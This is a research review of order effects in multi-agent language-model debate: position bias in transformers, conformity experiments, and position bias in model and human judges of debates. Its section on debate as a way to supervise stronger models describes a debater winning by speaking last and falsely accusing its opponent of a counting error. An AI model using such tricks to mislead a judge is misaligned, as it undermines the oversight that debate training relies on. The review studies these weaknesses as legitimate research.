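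Some tasks show no clear effect. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised 500 or 1,000 public comments. Scores for how well the summaries represented each comment did not consistently rise or fall with the comment's place in the list. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose among song titles in random order, and most models showed little position bias, less than human participants did. Unlike a debater, who has to settle on one answer, a model writing a summary can include many comments.

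### Why early or late text might carry more weight

Researchers have traced some position effects to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw information from other tokens. Causal masking limits each token to drawing on itself and the tokens before it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that information can therefore flow from the first token to every later one, but never backwards. Models often give the opening tokens high attention even when their meaning is irrelevant, a pattern known as an attention sink.

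Suppose a prompt has three tokens, each token draws equally on itself and every token before it, and the model predicts the next word from the third token. After one layer, the third token contains equal shares of all three. After two layers, the first token's share is much larger, because the second token already contained some of the first.

Transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's existing content forward alongside what attention adds. These preserve the late tokens. If each token keeps half of its content in every layer and takes the other half from attention, the shares look quite different:

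| What the third token contains | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, half retained in each | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The last row is U-shaped, with more weight at both ends than in the middle. In a related effect that researchers call "lost in the middle", models perform worse on information in the middle of a long prompt.

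Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived a formula for a token's influence in long prompts in the attention-only case. With equal attention, the influence is proportional to (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!, where x is the token's position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and H is the number of layers. For two layers this is ln(1/x), so text a tenth of the way through has about 22 times the influence of text nine-tenths of the way through. Each further layer increases the relative influence of earlier text.

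Real models behave differently from the attention-only case. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) considers causal masking together with residual connections and positional encoding, which tells a model where tokens stand relative to one another. Masking favours early text, while residual connections and many positional encodings favour late text. The paper uses ten models with up to 176 billion parameters to estimate how strongly each layer mixes in information from other tokens.

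They then compared the predicted influence of each position with its measured influence, based on how much a tiny change to a token shifts the probability of the model's predicted next word. The average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. Many of the measured profiles were U-shaped. When they made attention stronger or weaker in six of the models, the balance between early and late text moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

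In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) found these biases towards early and late text even in short passages, and the pattern stayed stable when they scrambled the words.

None of these works tested the mechanisms in a multi-agent debate. Herasimchyk and colleagues also do not establish how their influence profiles relate to task performance. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of position without examining its cause, and *Mixture of Complementary Agents* attributes its result to a bias towards recent text without testing that explanation.

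A U-shaped profile favours both ends of the prompt, so it does not by itself explain why the last message should beat the first. The layout of a debate prompt might explain it, because the question usually comes at the start and pushes the first message further in, while only a short instruction follows the last message. Researchers could test the role of the architecture by adjusting attention as Herasimchyk and colleagues did, then checking whether the last message loses its advantage.

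### How the first speaker and the last message can both win

Xu and colleagues found that strong agents had more influence when they spoke first, while Zhang and colleagues found that correct answers had more effect at the end of the list. These results seem contradictory partly because Zhang and colleagues describe agents lower in the list as "speaking later", although all agents in their protocol answered simultaneously. As Xu and colleagues point out, Zhang and colleagues rearranged finished answers, whereas changing the speaking order changes what agents have read before they write.

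One simple rule can produce both results. Return to the three agents in which A would answer 595 alone, while B and C would answer 560. Suppose every agent copies the answer in the last message it has read, and does its own arithmetic only if it has read nothing. This is an extreme preference for the last position. The group decides by majority vote:

| Arrangement | A writes | B writes | C writes | Group's answer |
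|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, A speaks first | 595 | 595 | 595 | 595 |
| Sequential, A speaks last | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Simultaneous, A's answer last in the list | 560 | 595 | 595 | 595 |
| Simultaneous, A's answer first in the list | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560 |

The simultaneous rows show the second round, after each model has answered alone. A first answered 595, while B and C answered 560. When A's answer is at the bottom of their lists, B and C both switch to 595. A has read only 560 from the other two and switches away from 595, but 595 still wins by two votes to one. When A's answer is at the top, B and C each read the other's 560 last and keep 560.

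In the sequential rows, A's answer wins when A speaks first, even though every agent follows the last message it reads. B reads A's 595 and repeats it, so the last message C reads, which is B's, also contains 595. When A speaks last, B and C have already written 560, and A copies them before anyone has written 595.

Real agents do not follow a rule this crude. The example proves that the findings are compatible, but not that this process produced either of them. The two experiments also differ in setup. Xu and colleagues combined models of unequal ability and let them debate for four rounds, while Zhang and colleagues' main results come from ten copies of one model and a single debate round.

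The sequential experiment may include some last-position advantage. When the strong agent spoke last in a round, its message was the last one the next round's first speaker read. If that helped the strong agent, the harm from reading two other answers before its first turn was larger than the measured gap in influence. Separating the two effects would require a sequential debate with a shuffled transcript, which neither team ran.

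*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides a looser parallel from a simulated market in which agents shopped for customers. When three identical businesses appeared in a search result, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. But across the models tested, the business whose proposal arrived first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time without waiting to compare others, so a later position could not help.

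## Conformity and persuasion: why later agents follow earlier ones

Suppose agent A answers 225 to the treasure-chest question, and agent B reads this and also writes 225. A's working may have persuaded B. B may instead have taken another agent's answer as evidence, regardless of the working. Or B may have become more likely to write 225 just because the number was in its prompt, whether or not it was attributed to an agent. B might also have made the same mistake alone, in which case A had no influence.

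The final answers look the same in each case, but the effects on the group differ. If agents move only towards good arguments, a better answer given later should replace a bad opening one. If they move towards whatever others hold, or whatever they have just read, the first answer can spread even if it is wrong.

### When copying is the sensible choice

An agent that cares only about being right may still do best by copying others. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed this for people who choose one after another. Each person has some private information and sees what earlier people chose, but not what they knew. At some point the earlier choices outweigh any one person's private information. From then on, everyone makes the same choice regardless of their own information.

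Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of a town where a French and an Italian restaurant have just opened. Suppose each is equally likely to be better, and nine diners choose in turn, each with a private tip that is right 70% of the time. A diner whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own tip, as in *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025).

1. The first diner has only a tip, and follows it.
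2. The second diner can work out the first one's tip from the choice. If their tips disagree, the two cancel out and the second diner follows their own. Either way, the second choice reveals the second tip.
3. If the first two chose Italian and the third diner's tip is French, the third has two tips for Italian and one for French. One Italian tip cancels the French one, which leaves a 70% chance that Italian is better. The third diner should therefore choose Italian whatever their own tip.
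4. The fourth diner knows that the third would have chosen Italian anyway, learns nothing from that choice, and faces the same decision as the third. So does everyone after.

The first two tips are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They disagree with the remaining probability of 0.42, and the third diner then chooses as if first. Eight diners make four such pairs, so the chance of a correct cascade is 0.49 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + 0.42³), or 81.9%. All four pairs disagree 3.1% of the time. The ninth diner then has the deciding vote and is right 70% of the time, which adds 2.2 percentage points. In total, the majority of the nine is right 84% of the time.

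If the nine chose simultaneously, without seeing one another's choices, their majority would be right 90% of the time. As the group grows, the accuracy of the sequence levels off at 84.5%, while that of a majority of independent votes approaches 100%. It still makes sense for each diner in the sequence to take account of earlier choices, because doing so raises the third diner's accuracy from 70% to 78% and the ninth's to 84%. The group does worse because a diner who copies adds no new information to the vote.

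The result depends on how readily people copy. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that a person with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin. Under that rule, the second diner sometimes copies the first despite a contrary tip, so a cascade can start from a single tip. The nine diners then reach a correct majority only about 75% of the time.

### How language models differ from the diners

Copies of one model do not make independent mistakes. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions separately. One copy was right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right 76.2% of the time. Five independent voters of that accuracy would have reached about 90%. When agents share most of their mistakes, the group has less accuracy to lose by speaking in sequence, because a vote on separate answers would have added little.

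A diner also has a tip before seeing anyone else's choice, whereas an agent in a sequential debate may never work out its own answer independently. But agents usually read each other's reasoning as well as their answers, and that reasoning could reveal a mistake and stop a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can see earlier signals, a long enough run of contrary signals will reverse the group's choice. However, an agent that has adopted an answer can write new reasoning for it, which later agents may mistake for independent support.

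Finally, the diners know how reliable everyone's tips are. Debate prompts rarely include this information, so researchers testing the theory have to supply it. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) did so in an investment task, where the model had a 70% accurate clue and read the decisions of one to three analysts who were also 70% accurate. One opposing analyst should leave the model undecided, and two should make it switch. Without these figures, a model may give a single earlier answer much more weight than it deserves.

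In the song experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, agents saw what others had chosen but not why, much like the diners. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Later agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight separate populations of 720 agents with the songs in random order, and another eight with the songs ranked by recommendations.

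The same song could become popular in one population and not in another. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to agents who saw no counts did. This held for all 13 models with ranked lists and for 12 with random lists. On average, the models' recommendations departed further from independent judgment than people's choices did in a similar experiment, about nine times as far with random lists and four times as far with ranked ones. The comparison is rough because the people listened to music and the models read lyrics. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, departed much less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure with ranked lists.

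### Moral verdicts given together and in turn

Sachdeva and van Nuenen took their 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. The agents chose among five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. The researchers told the agents to prioritize the correct verdict and not to switch merely to reach agreement.

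In the simultaneous debates between two models, GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its mind:

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | First-named model changed its verdict | Second-named model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 34.1% | 33.3% |

Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, although the two had disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas.

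By contrast, nearly 90% of sequential debates ended in agreement in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second. The two models agreed on only 66.1% of dilemmas when they answered independently, so reading Claude's verdict first seems to have changed GPT-4.1's on roughly a quarter of the dilemmas. In the reverse order, only 40% of debates ended in the first round, which means Claude disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often after reading its verdict than when the two answered independently. Sachdeva and van Nuenen do not explain this, but one possibility is that an instruction to debate leads Claude to look for points of difference once it has something to respond to.

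Gemini also followed readily. When it spoke second, about 90% of its debates ended in one round, whichever model went first. When all three models took turns, almost every debate ended in agreement, but the verdict could depend on the order. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude third, over 70% of dilemmas ended with the verdict GPT-4.1 tended to give, which cleared the poster and blamed the other party. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

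### An equation for inertia and conformity

To compare the models, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives each possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = θ + φ + α · same + γ_prev · n_prev + γ_within · n_within

- **θ** is how much a language model favours verdict v in general. GPT-4.1, for example, has a high value for clearing the poster and blaming the other party.
- **φ** is how much this particular dilemma favours v, whichever model is judging.
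- **α · same** is the inertia term. "Same" is 1 if the model gave verdict v in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
- **γ_prev · n_prev** measures conformity to earlier rounds, where n_prev is how often others gave v in them.
- **γ_within · n_within** measures conformity within a round, where n_within is how many agents have already given v in the current one. It is always 0 in a simultaneous debate.

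To get probabilities, the equation raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total for all five verdicts. Adding γ to one verdict's score therefore multiplies its odds by e^γ, which is called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The table includes DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested in a separate set of debates:

| Model | Own previous verdict | Each matching verdict from earlier rounds | Each matching verdict in the same round |
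|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Suppose each model, answering alone, would give the verdict "both at fault" 30% of the time, which means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. If another agent gives that verdict just before it, GPT-4.1's odds rise by a factor of 9.20, its odds ratio, to 3.94, a probability of about 80%. The probability would rise to about 69% for Gemini and 31% for Claude, but fall to about 18% for DeepSeek, whose odds ratio is below 1.

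These estimates depend somewhat on what else the equation includes. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed for differences between individual debates, GPT-4.1's odds ratio fell to about 6.2, which would give 73% instead of 80%. Another version, which lets conformity depend on what the model said before, fits the data better. It suggests that a verdict just given by another agent had little effect on Claude's unless it matched Claude's own from the previous round, in which case Claude was much more likely to repeat that verdict. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

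### How one model can be both stubborn and conforming

The equation shows how GPT-4.1 could be so stubborn in simultaneous debates and yet so conforming in sequential ones. Suppose that on some dilemma GPT-4.1 would alone clear the poster 60% of the time, blame both sides 30% of the time and choose something else 10% of the time. Its partner says that both are at fault:

| When GPT-4.1 gives its verdict | Clears the poster | Blames both | Other |
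|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading anything | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Sequential, round 1, just after its partner | 17% | 80% | 3% |
| Simultaneous, round 2, after clearing the poster in round 1 | 91% | 7% | 2% |

In the sequential debate, GPT-4.1 has no earlier verdict to keep, so inertia plays no part and its partner's verdict has its full effect. In the simultaneous debate, GPT-4.1 has already given a verdict when it sees its partner's. Inertia multiplies the odds that it repeats that verdict by 8.31, while its partner's verdict has an odds ratio of only 1.30. GPT-4.1 tends to keep its first answer in both cases, but in the sequential debate that answer often follows its partner's. This also helps to explain why a first-speaker advantage can last through several rounds.

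Consistent opinions may partly explain inertia. The equation has a term for each model's general preferences and one for each dilemma, but none for a particular model's view of a particular dilemma. If GPT-4.1 would reach the same verdict on a dilemma every time, this would add to the inertia estimate even if reading its earlier verdict had no effect. When the researchers asked each model about the dilemmas again, alone and with no record of the debate, GPT-4.1 repeated its first-round verdict 85–87% of the time, Claude 71–78% and Gemini 53–54%. The models rank in the same order on inertia.

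The conformity terms have a similar limitation. Every message contained a verdict and an explanation, so an odds ratio of 9.20 does not show whether GPT-4.1 was persuaded by the explanation, deferred to the other agent, or followed the text it had just read.

### The same answer without a speaker

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the other agents and kept their answer. They gave six small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions from seven sets. After each first answer, they inserted six lines that all asserted the same wrong option, and asked again. Only the supposed source of the lines varied. The table shows how often the models abandoned an answer that had been right:

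| What the model read before answering again | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same words from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Conversational messages from named people | 66.8% |
| The same words from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the answer wasn't attributed to anyone. Attributing it to numbered people made it less persuasive, and attributing it to experts added 13 points. If the researchers had tested only the expert panel, they might have credited the whole 79.4% to deference.

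Only 15.2% of right answers changed when the lines asserted an option that did not exist, such as E when the choices ended at D, so the models were not simply reacting to any contradiction. In a test of two of the models on two question sets, a bare assertion overturned 97.0% of right answers, a "retrieved reference" 98.9%, and the same words labelled as an unrelated random string 52.0%. Part of the effect therefore comes from the models treating the text as information about the answer. But the 52.0% figure suggests that reading an answer can change a model's choice even when the prompt gives it reason to ignore the text.

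Although the lines have no named speaker, they come with a request to answer again, and a model may assume that the person asking wrote them. The experiment shows that the effect doesn't require a visible group, but it doesn't rule out social influence.

If agent B copies agent A in a sequential debate, agent C reads the same answer twice. A rational agent would realise that the copy adds nothing, but Hu and Qu also found that models were swayed more by repetition than by independent agreement. One line repeated six times overturned 74.7% of right answers, compared with 62.7% for six different speakers. With only one line, the figures were 91.6% when it was unattributed and 51.3% when it came from a named speaker.

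### Changes of mind with and without peers

Hao and colleagues asked how many of the changed answers in a debate would have changed without it. They took 1,040 questions on which their five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed, giving 5,200 individual answers. Each agent then answered again in three separate tests, starting each time from its own first answer. In one test it only reconsidered, in another it saw the other agents' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

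| What happened | Share of the 5,200 answers |
|---|---|
| Changed on reconsidering alone | 37.0% |
| Otherwise stable, but adopted another agent's answer after seeing answers only | 18.5% |
| Changed to another agent's answer only after seeing the reasoning | 9.4% |
| Never changed | 32.4% |
| Other patterns | 2.8% |

After seeing the others' answers, 46.9% of agents changed their own, but more than half of those also changed in the first test, when they saw no other answers. A study without that test would have overstated conformity. Among the agents that were stable alone, 29.3% adopted another agent's answer after seeing it, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. Their baseline, the share of agents that changed alone, was 37.0%. This is much higher than Hu and Qu's 10.3%, probably in part because Hao and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered inconsistently.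 The baseline also varied greatly by model, from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus changed its answers less often when it could see the other agents' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it more stable.

Conformity sometimes helped. Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 turned a wrong answer into a right one, 295 did the opposite, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Agents that changed their answers only after reading the others' reasoning did no better, with 146 moving to the right answer and 166 moving away from it. These agents were not swayed by the answers alone, so the split does not measure the value of reasoning in general. But a majority vote after full debate was right 77.35% of the time, the same as when each agent reconsidered alone, and the debate used 57% more tokens.

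The number of peers with the right answer strongly affected whether an agent corrected its mistake. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that an agent had got wrong and varied how many of its four peers answered correctly. When the agent answered again, its accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer therefore helped little against three that shared a wrong answer, which fits the idea that a strong agent loses influence when it speaks after a majority has formed. The order of the peers' answers mattered less. Shuffling them changed the strict-conformity rate by under two percentage points on one question set, as one might expect when the peers are interchangeable copies.

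### Arguments and group labels

To measure what an argument adds, Hao and colleagues showed agents one peer with a fixed wrong answer and changed only how the peer presented it. They deliberately chose questions on which GPT-4o was easy to mislead, so the differences between rows are more informative than the levels:

| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
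|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer with a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer with generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer with a plausible but false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with an argument about the question itself, so they were responding to the content but not checking it well enough to find the error. GPT-4o was also swayed by text that only resembled reasoning, while the same text made DeepSeek more resistant. Length alone may explain some of the effect of the longer presentations.

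Models also appear to respond to who is speaking. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without group labels, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. When the researchers told each model that it belonged to Group Blue, the models adopted the answer 16.4% of the time if the other participants were also in Group Blue, and 4.2% of the time if they were in Group Green. The groups had no meaning and the answers were identical, so the labels must have caused the difference.

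This is compatible with Hu and Qu's results, since an answer can have a large effect even when no speaker is named, and a label can still raise or lower that effect. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the rate without labels from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the difference between groups. Soffer and colleagues found much less conformity overall than Hu and Qu did, but the two teams used different models, questions and prompts, so neither figure is a general rate for language models.

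### What holds for newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best. In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six recent models for *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They replaced Asch's lines with ten sentences, each missing a word.

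Each model first filled each blank 100 times, which showed which words it favoured. It then chose between pairs of words in multiple-choice questions, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. With ten participants, the average increase in how often the models chose that word was:

| Word chosen by the other participants | Increase |
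|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, very different in meaning | 0 points |

In one fill-in-the-blank sentence, a student sees trigonometry problems in an exam and cannot shake a feeling of ____. GPT-6 Sol's top choice was "dread", and it never chose the alternative "anxiety" when it answered without seeing other participants' choices. When told that five participants had chosen "anxiety", it chose that word 96 times out of 100. It never chose "excitement", no matter how many participants had.

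All six models conformed. For words they often wrote themselves, the increase with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average effect grew as the number of participants rose to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. If the same holds in a sequential debate, the first few speakers to agree would do most of the persuading.

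The results suggest that recent models still follow others when several answers are defensible, as in many moral dilemmas, but resist answers that clearly do not fit. Hu and Qu's small models were less selective, and abandoned 60.7% of their right answers even when the wrong option in the inserted lines was picked at random. The difference may be due to the task as well as to progress, since choosing a word is different from solving a problem. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also had no condition without speakers, so their experiment cannot show how much of the shift was social. The participants did not give reasons or respond to the model.

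Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group could lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, even if the model would reject the final answer outright. A sequential conversation could allow this, because each speaker can depart slightly from the one before. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not test such a sequence.

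## Order and the verdict of a judge

In most of the debates described so far, the agents had to reach an answer themselves. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims, and a judge who could not easily find the answer alone picks the winner. Developers can then reward the winning model in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this method from round-robin discussions that end in a majority vote.

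The method rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie" (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*). If so, the side with the true answer should usually win, and training should favour honest arguments. But if judges tend to pick whoever speaks second, a false answer can win by going second, and training then rewards the model that defended it.

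### The last word and the favoured position

Suppose one model argues that a treasure chest holds 595 gems and another argues for 560. In its final turn, the second speaker, who defends 560, falsely claims that its opponent counted 35 diamonds twice. The first speaker has no turn left to point out the error. The claim may mislead a judge who cannot check the arithmetic, even if the judge weighs every argument fairly. The rules of the debate create this advantage, because over three rounds the second speaker can reply to all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first speaker can reply to only two.

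A judge may also favour a position regardless of the text in it. If two models write answers independently, neither answer rebuts the other, so a judge that picks the second answer in both orders has a position bias.

Researchers use several kinds of swap to look for these effects:

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What a change of verdict can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Labels: side A becomes side B, and the reverse | the arguments and their order | a preference for a label |
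| Presentation: the finished arguments trade places | the wording of the arguments | a preference for a position in the text |
| Speakers: the debate runs again and the other side opens | the question, the debaters and their answers | the total effect of speaking order |

The total effect of speaking second includes having the last word, any benefit from reading the opponent's argument before writing, and any position bias in the judge. Rerunning a debate with the speaking order reversed also produces new arguments, so a single pair of debates can end differently by chance. Showing the judge the same arguments in the opposite order avoids this problem, but it rarely works for a sequential debate, because a reply makes little sense before the argument it answers.

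### People judging debates about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a short detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The sides alternated for six speeches, in which each side described the case, made its accusation and then rebutted the other's. The judges never saw the story, and they earned a bonus for choosing the side that accused the culprit (the "true side" below).

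The researchers mainly wanted to know whether rhetorical tricks, such as jargon or padding, sway human judges. In 64 of their 68 debates, one side used such a trick. The other four debates, one for each story, had no manipulation. The judges chose correctly this often:

| Debates | True side spoke first | True side spoke second | Both orders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (369 judges) | 63% | 41% | 52% |
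| Unmanipulated (72 judges) | 75% | 32% | 51% |

In the unmanipulated debates, accuracy across both speaking orders was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The results would have suggested that debate helps people find the truth if the true side had always spoken first, and that people do worse than guessing after reading a debate if it had always spoken second.

The gap in accuracy between the two orders, 21.5 percentage points, was also larger than the effect the study set out to measure. Moving a rhetorical trick from one side to the other changed the share of judges who chose a given side by about 17 points.

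### Why these results do not isolate speaking order

The speaking order never changed within a story. The true side always opened in two stories and always spoke second in the other two, so any comparison of the orders is also a comparison of different stories. Liu and colleagues give accuracy by story for the 242 judges whose written explanations they analysed. The last column restates those figures as the share of judges who chose the first speaker:

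| Story | First speaker | Judges who were right | Judges who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | true side | 72% | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | true side | 66% | 66% |
| The Missing Briefcase | false side | 29% | 71% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | false side | 51% | 49% |

The first two stories may have been easier. In the necklace story, marks from high heels on a carpet point to the thief. Of the judges of that story who relied mainly on physical evidence, 29 of 34 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. In the two stories where the true side spoke second, judges relied on physical evidence only three times in total. A difference in clues could therefore explain the gap in accuracy even if order had no effect.

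The paper's appendix states that the design lets researchers estimate position effects "without confounding", because the true side spoke first in half of the stories. But this balance does not make the two halves equally difficult. The appendix compares all the judges by speaking order without adjusting for story, and no statistical adjustment could solve the problem, because nobody judged the same story with the speakers reversed.

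The reported significance (p < 0.001) also overstates the evidence, because it treats the 369 judges as separate tests of speaking order when only four stories differed in order. If order had no effect and the researchers had chosen at random the two stories in which the true side would open, they would have had a one in six chance of picking the two easiest.

The results still hint at a preference for the first speaker, whom most judges chose in three of the four stories. If order did not matter, the first and second speakers would be equally likely to win. Four stories are too few to rule out a coincidence.

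Liu and colleagues also showed the debates to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the unmanipulated debates, the models chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second, the opposite of the human pattern. Twenty-four verdicts are too few to establish a preference, but the stories that were easier for people were not easier for these models.

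Running each story in both orders would have shown whether speaking order affected the judge's verdict. The researchers had most of the material they needed, because each speech followed a fixed plan and did not depend on the opponent's exact wording.

### Model judges in 2023 and 2024

Early studies of model judges mostly asked a model which of two chatbot answers was better. According to *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the judges in those studies most often favoured the first answer.

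Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on debates of three to five rounds from debate.org. The site's users had judged the side that spoke last to be the winner about 68% of the time, so a model that favours the last speaker could look accurate. To prevent this, the researchers built a sample of 1,300 debates in which the last speaker had won exactly half the time.

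GPT-3.5 showed three separate preferences on this sample. It favoured some labels, such as "B" over "A". It favoured whichever side the final question named second. When the researchers kept the order of names in that question fixed, it also favoured the side that had ended the debate:

| Labels for the Pro and Con sides | Verdicts for Pro when Pro spoke last | Verdicts for Con when Con spoke last |
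|---|---|---|
| A and B | 61% | 67% |
| P and C | 62% | 71% |
| 1 and −1 | 37% | 89% |
| Pro and Con | 65% | 63% |

A judge that ignored order and had no preference between the sides would choose each side about 50% of the time in every condition. With the labels 1 and −1, the judge preferred "−1" so strongly that Con won most verdicts even when Pro spoke last. Averaged over both columns, GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker 63–67% of the time with every set of labels. GPT-4 also favoured the last speaker. The experiment does not show why, since the side that ends a debate has both the last word and the last position in the text.

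*Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case from 22 university competition debates, in which four teams compete and two of them speak in the second half. GPT-4 judged each debate three times. It chose the team that spoke last in 56 of 66 verdicts and never chose a team from the first half. The human judges had named the last team sole or joint winner in only 6 of the 22 debates.

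Liang and colleagues suggest that when the arguments are similarly strong, a model may prefer the last speaker because nobody has refuted it. However, when the weaker model ChatGPT analysed the same debates one speech at a time and judged from its own notes, it chose the last team in only 17 of 66 verdicts, even though the final speech was still unrebutted. This comparison changed both the model and the method, so it does not show how much the speech-by-speech analysis would have helped GPT-4.

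### More recent model judges

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 use pairs of finished texts. Neither text answers the other, so neither side has the last word, and swapping their order directly tests whether order affects the judge's verdict.

Many judges still change their verdicts when the order is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* had four models compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120B chose the same position both times for 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses containing advertisements, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the most consistent judge did so 24.4% of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was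 inconsistent on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts.

A second measure can make the same judges look much better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the share of wins for the first position departs from 50%. Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs in both orders, and its choice depends on position for 30 of them:

| How the 30 pairs divide | Pairs on which a swap changes the winner | Wins for the first position | Measured bias |
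|---|---|---|---|
| 15 favour the first position, 15 the second | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| All 30 favour the second position | 30% | 35% | 0.15 |

The two judges are equally inconsistent, but only one has a measured bias. Among 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. If Qwen never declared a tie, a bias of 0.192 means its verdict depended on position for at least 38% of pairs. Gemini had almost no overall preference for either position, but its individual verdicts could still have been unstable. Frontier and reasoning models generally had less position bias than small or cheap ones, but they still had some.

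Nor do recent judges share the early preference for the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries in which swapping the order affected the verdict:

| Judge | Affected comparisons | Favoured the first position | Favoured the second position | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
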